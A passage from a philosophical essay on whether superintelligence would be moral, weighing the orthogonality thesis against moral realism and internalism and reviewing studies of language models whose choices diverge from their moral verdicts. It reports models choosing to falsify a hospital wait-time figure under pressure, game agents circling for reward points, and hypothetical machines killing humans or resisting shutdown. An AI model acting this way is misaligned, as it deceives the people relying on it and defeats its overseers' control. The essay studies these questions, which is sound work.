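*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states this assumption as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine might use enormous skill of this kind only to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

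The Humean theory supports the thesis, because it implies that moral beliefs alone would not give the machine a motive. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override any motive its moral beliefs produced. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring any beliefs that motivate. Or it might work in such an alien way that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

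He also considers moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, as the Good does on Mackie's reading of Plato. He says a machine could be excellent at planning but lack some faculty needed to comprehend these facts. He makes a similar point with Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans carefully for his future but never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

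Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis without taking sides on moral realism. He argues that anyone who rejects this version must think there is some goal that no highly capable machine could have, so a society would fail to build a machine with that goal even if it spent a million years and vast resources trying. He finds this extraordinary. But someone who thinks that moral facts govern the conduct of whoever knows them already believes that no such machine could have seriously immoral goals, so the argument shows what that view implies without refuting it.

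### The argument from moral knowledge

The opposing argument combines moral realism with internalism:

1. There are objective moral truths, including truths about what a superintelligence ought to do.
2. These truths are discoverable, and a superintelligence would discover them.
3. So it would judge, correctly, that it morally ought to do certain things.
4. Necessarily, whoever makes such a judgement is motivated to act on it.
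5. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

The mathematician Olle Häggström looked for weaknesses in Bostrom's theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018). In a later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for a combination of three theses that would force a superintelligence to be moral. The theses are that moral realism is true, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and that knowing this truth compels such an agent to act on it. Häggström calls the second thesis cognitivism, although it is stronger than the claim that moral judgements are beliefs. He is sceptical of the combination but gives it some probability, and he concludes that this possibility reduces the danger from superintelligence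 without removing it.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Based on those figures, anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent could hold both views, and Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists. Many internalists also accept only a conditional version of internalism.

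Häggström was answering a paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that the case for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say a machine would need general intelligence, which includes skill at ethical reasoning, to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for skill at achieving given goals. They imagine a superintelligent Go player that works out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, and ask why it should not also realise that killing them is bad.

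Häggström replies that if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", killing everyone is not bad. If the machine considers changing its goal, it will choose whichever goal would produce more wins, which is normally the one it has. (Sometimes a machine would have reason to change. One that wanted only paperclips might adopt a new goal if a stronger machine threatened to destroy its paperclips otherwise, much as Hume thought people had selfish reasons to cultivate benevolence.) But Häggström admits that this reply assumes the machine evaluates goals by the one it already has. The reply would fail if there were an objective standard that moved whoever knew it.

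Other opponents of Bostrom claim a looser connection. According to Dung, Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on each other, so that engineers could not easily remove the second ability without damaging the first. In a summary of his article, Dung also reports Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists scientists as evidence against such a connection, including Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii. We can learn little about machines from either set of examples, because all these scientists had human emotions and a human upbringing as well as high intelligence.

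*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and machines will come to share moral values. It adds that a machine would adopt the objective values if it were a genuine moral agent, even if its designers did not want it to. But the paper accepts that moral agents can break moral rules, which is why we can blame them. If people can know a rule and break it, it is unclear why a machine could not. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis without appealing to moral facts. It argues that intelligence and values are not completely separate.

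Many people find the conclusion natural without any argument. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, asked participants about people and AI systems that were more or less skilled at achieving their goals. Participants expected the more skilled ones to have greater moral motivation as well as greater moral competence. This expectation may be sensible for humans, but people's willingness to extend it to machines is not evidence that it is reliable for machines.

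### Why intelligence might not bring moral judgement

Dung first distinguishes answering moral questions from caring about the answers. A machine could write better ethics papers than any philosopher and have no goal except making paperclips. Internalists will object that such a machine could not be making moral judgements, so in a second reply Dung grants for the sake of argument that there are moral truths, that they are knowable, and that simple internalism is true.

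The second reply disputes the inference from the machine's intelligence to its moral judgements. Internalists already have to explain how a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and be completely indifferent to morality. They say that she uses moral words in Hare's inverted commas or lacks the concepts, not that she would care if she were cleverer. They could say the same about a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

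A defender of the argument could answer that a machine without moral judgements would be ignorant of moral facts, and so would not surpass us in every field. The strength of this answer depends on why judgement and motivation go together. If Tresan or the non-cognitivists are right, the machine, like an unmoved Mara, is not obviously missing any fact.

Dung's reply is weaker if moral beliefs motivate by themselves. The unmoved machine would then lack a true belief that ordinary people have, and Dung would need to explain how something so intelligent could have missed it. One explanation is Bostrom's suggestion that the machine might lack a faculty. But if Railton is right, it may be hard to build a machine that lacks this faculty but is otherwise highly intelligent.

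The conditional versions of internalism give the argument less support. Dung points out that a superintelligence might not meet the condition of being psychologically normal or practically rational. We might expect a very capable machine to have the coherent attitudes that Smith's version requires, but it could become coherent by giving up the judgement that it ought to spare people. On communal versions, a machine might count as making moral judgements because it learned moral words from people who care about morality, and still be wholly unmoved by those judgements.

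Dung also finds tentative support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward that engineers specify. Engineers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to circle indefinitely because this earned them points. These are narrow skills, though, and Dung leaves open whether training with an arbitrary reward could produce the range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

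### How much a moral motive would change

Even if the machine made moral judgements and they motivated it, simple internalism guarantees only some motivation. A strong desire for paperclips could outweigh it, just as Mara's wish to clear her debt can outweigh a weak inclination to return the wallet. Häggström avoids this problem by requiring a form of internalism on which moral knowledge compels action, but that is close to the view Mackie found in Plato, which contemporary philosophers reject.

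A weak moral motive might be enough if acting rightly required the machine to give up very little. Häggström quotes Bostrom's proposal that, if morality turns out to require as much pleasure as possible, machines fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure but leave us the Milky Way, one of more than a hundred billion galaxies. If a paperclip-making machine could similarly spare humanity by giving up about one hundred-billionth of its paperclips, its moral motive would only have to outweigh its desire for that fraction. But while people could still switch the machine off, sparing them might mean losing nearly all its paperclips.

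A machine whose strongest motive was to act morally would not necessarily be safe for us either. If morality required maximizing pleasure, a machine that followed it without Bostrom's compromise would convert human beings into more efficient producers of pleasure.

### Understanding, intending and being moved

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A page of the book's online supplement, *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, argues that a machine would not recognise our worth in a way that moved it to act. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish understanding a moral precept from being motivated to follow it. They say ChatGPT seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication, yet it has talked such people out of doing so. They add that people who learn they evolved to reproduce do not start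 donating to every sperm or egg bank they can.

The comparison with evolution will not persuade an internalist, because learning what natural selection favoured is not the same as judging that one ought to do it. But internalists can accept that a machine could understand a precept and be indifferent to it, as long as they deny that the machine has made a moral judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about what the machine would do is therefore compatible with both internalism and externalism.

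In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) asks when we should say that a machine has an ethics of its own rather than rules its designers imposed. One of his conditions is moral intentionality, which means intending to do what is right on the basis of principles the machine has worked out for itself. He holds that this presupposes neither internalism nor externalism, because an intention is a commitment to a plan, not a desire. Somebody can intend to keep a promise without much desire to keep it. An externalist can therefore accept that a machine commits itself to acting on its moral judgement, even though the judgement does not motivate it.

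Lu is right that his definition is neutral, but the dispute remains. If motivation includes anything that inclines an agent to act, an intention to do right is already a moral motive. Internalists and externalists would then disagree about whether a machine could judge that it ought to do something without forming that intention. Lu's condition leaves this question open because it covers only machines that have the intention.

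### Whether language models act on their verdicts

Researchers have begun to compare language models' moral verdicts with what the models do. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 248 scenarios written with the help of other models. In one, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on getting the wait below 30. She can enter the true figure, enter 29, or ask for an extension. The study asked each model, in separate calls, which option Dana should choose and which it would choose as Dana. OLMo-3 consistently answered that Dana should enter the true figure, but as Dana it chose to enter 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

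Under pressure, OLMo-3 chose an option it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, and it did so less often when the pressure was removed. Meta's Llama-3.1 showed a similar difference, but three other models showed no detectable difference. One of those three, Tulu 3, started from the same trained network as Llama-3.1 and differed only in the later stages of training. This suggests that training can determine whether a model's choices match its judgements.

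*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) seems to point the other way. It gave six models cases in which somebody witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. The models' answers about themselves were closer to their answers about what was right than to their predictions of what people do. But the study compared the models' moral judgements only with what they said they would do, not with what they did. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between the values that ten models endorsed and the values their decisions expressed, and the same was true of human participants.

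These results cannot test internalism until we know whether a model's verdicts are moral judgements. If they are not, a model that acts against them is not a counterexample, just as an actor who acts against his lines is not. Lu thinks current models cannot reason morally, because they cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. If the verdicts are judgements, the results still do not refute simple internalism, because a model that enters 29 might have had some motivation to enter 38. Models that act in line with their verdicts do not confirm it either, since their training could have produced the verdicts and the choices separately.

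The design of Reblitz-Richardson's study has two further problems. The models gave their verdicts about Dana in the third person, whereas internalism concerns judgements about what one ought to do oneself. Kennett and Fine made the same objection to the tests on patients with brain damage. The models also reasoned before giving a verdict but had to choose an action immediately, which may explain part of the gap between their verdicts and their choices. When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved closer to their verdicts.

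The study also tested cases where following a written rule would harm someone who was not present. Reasoning about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule. We would expect this if "wrong", in the model's verdicts, meant roughly "against the stated rules", which would be a version of Hare's "inverted commas" use of moral words. But conscientious people also follow harmful rules because they think they ought to, so we cannot tell from this result which kind of verdict the model was giving.
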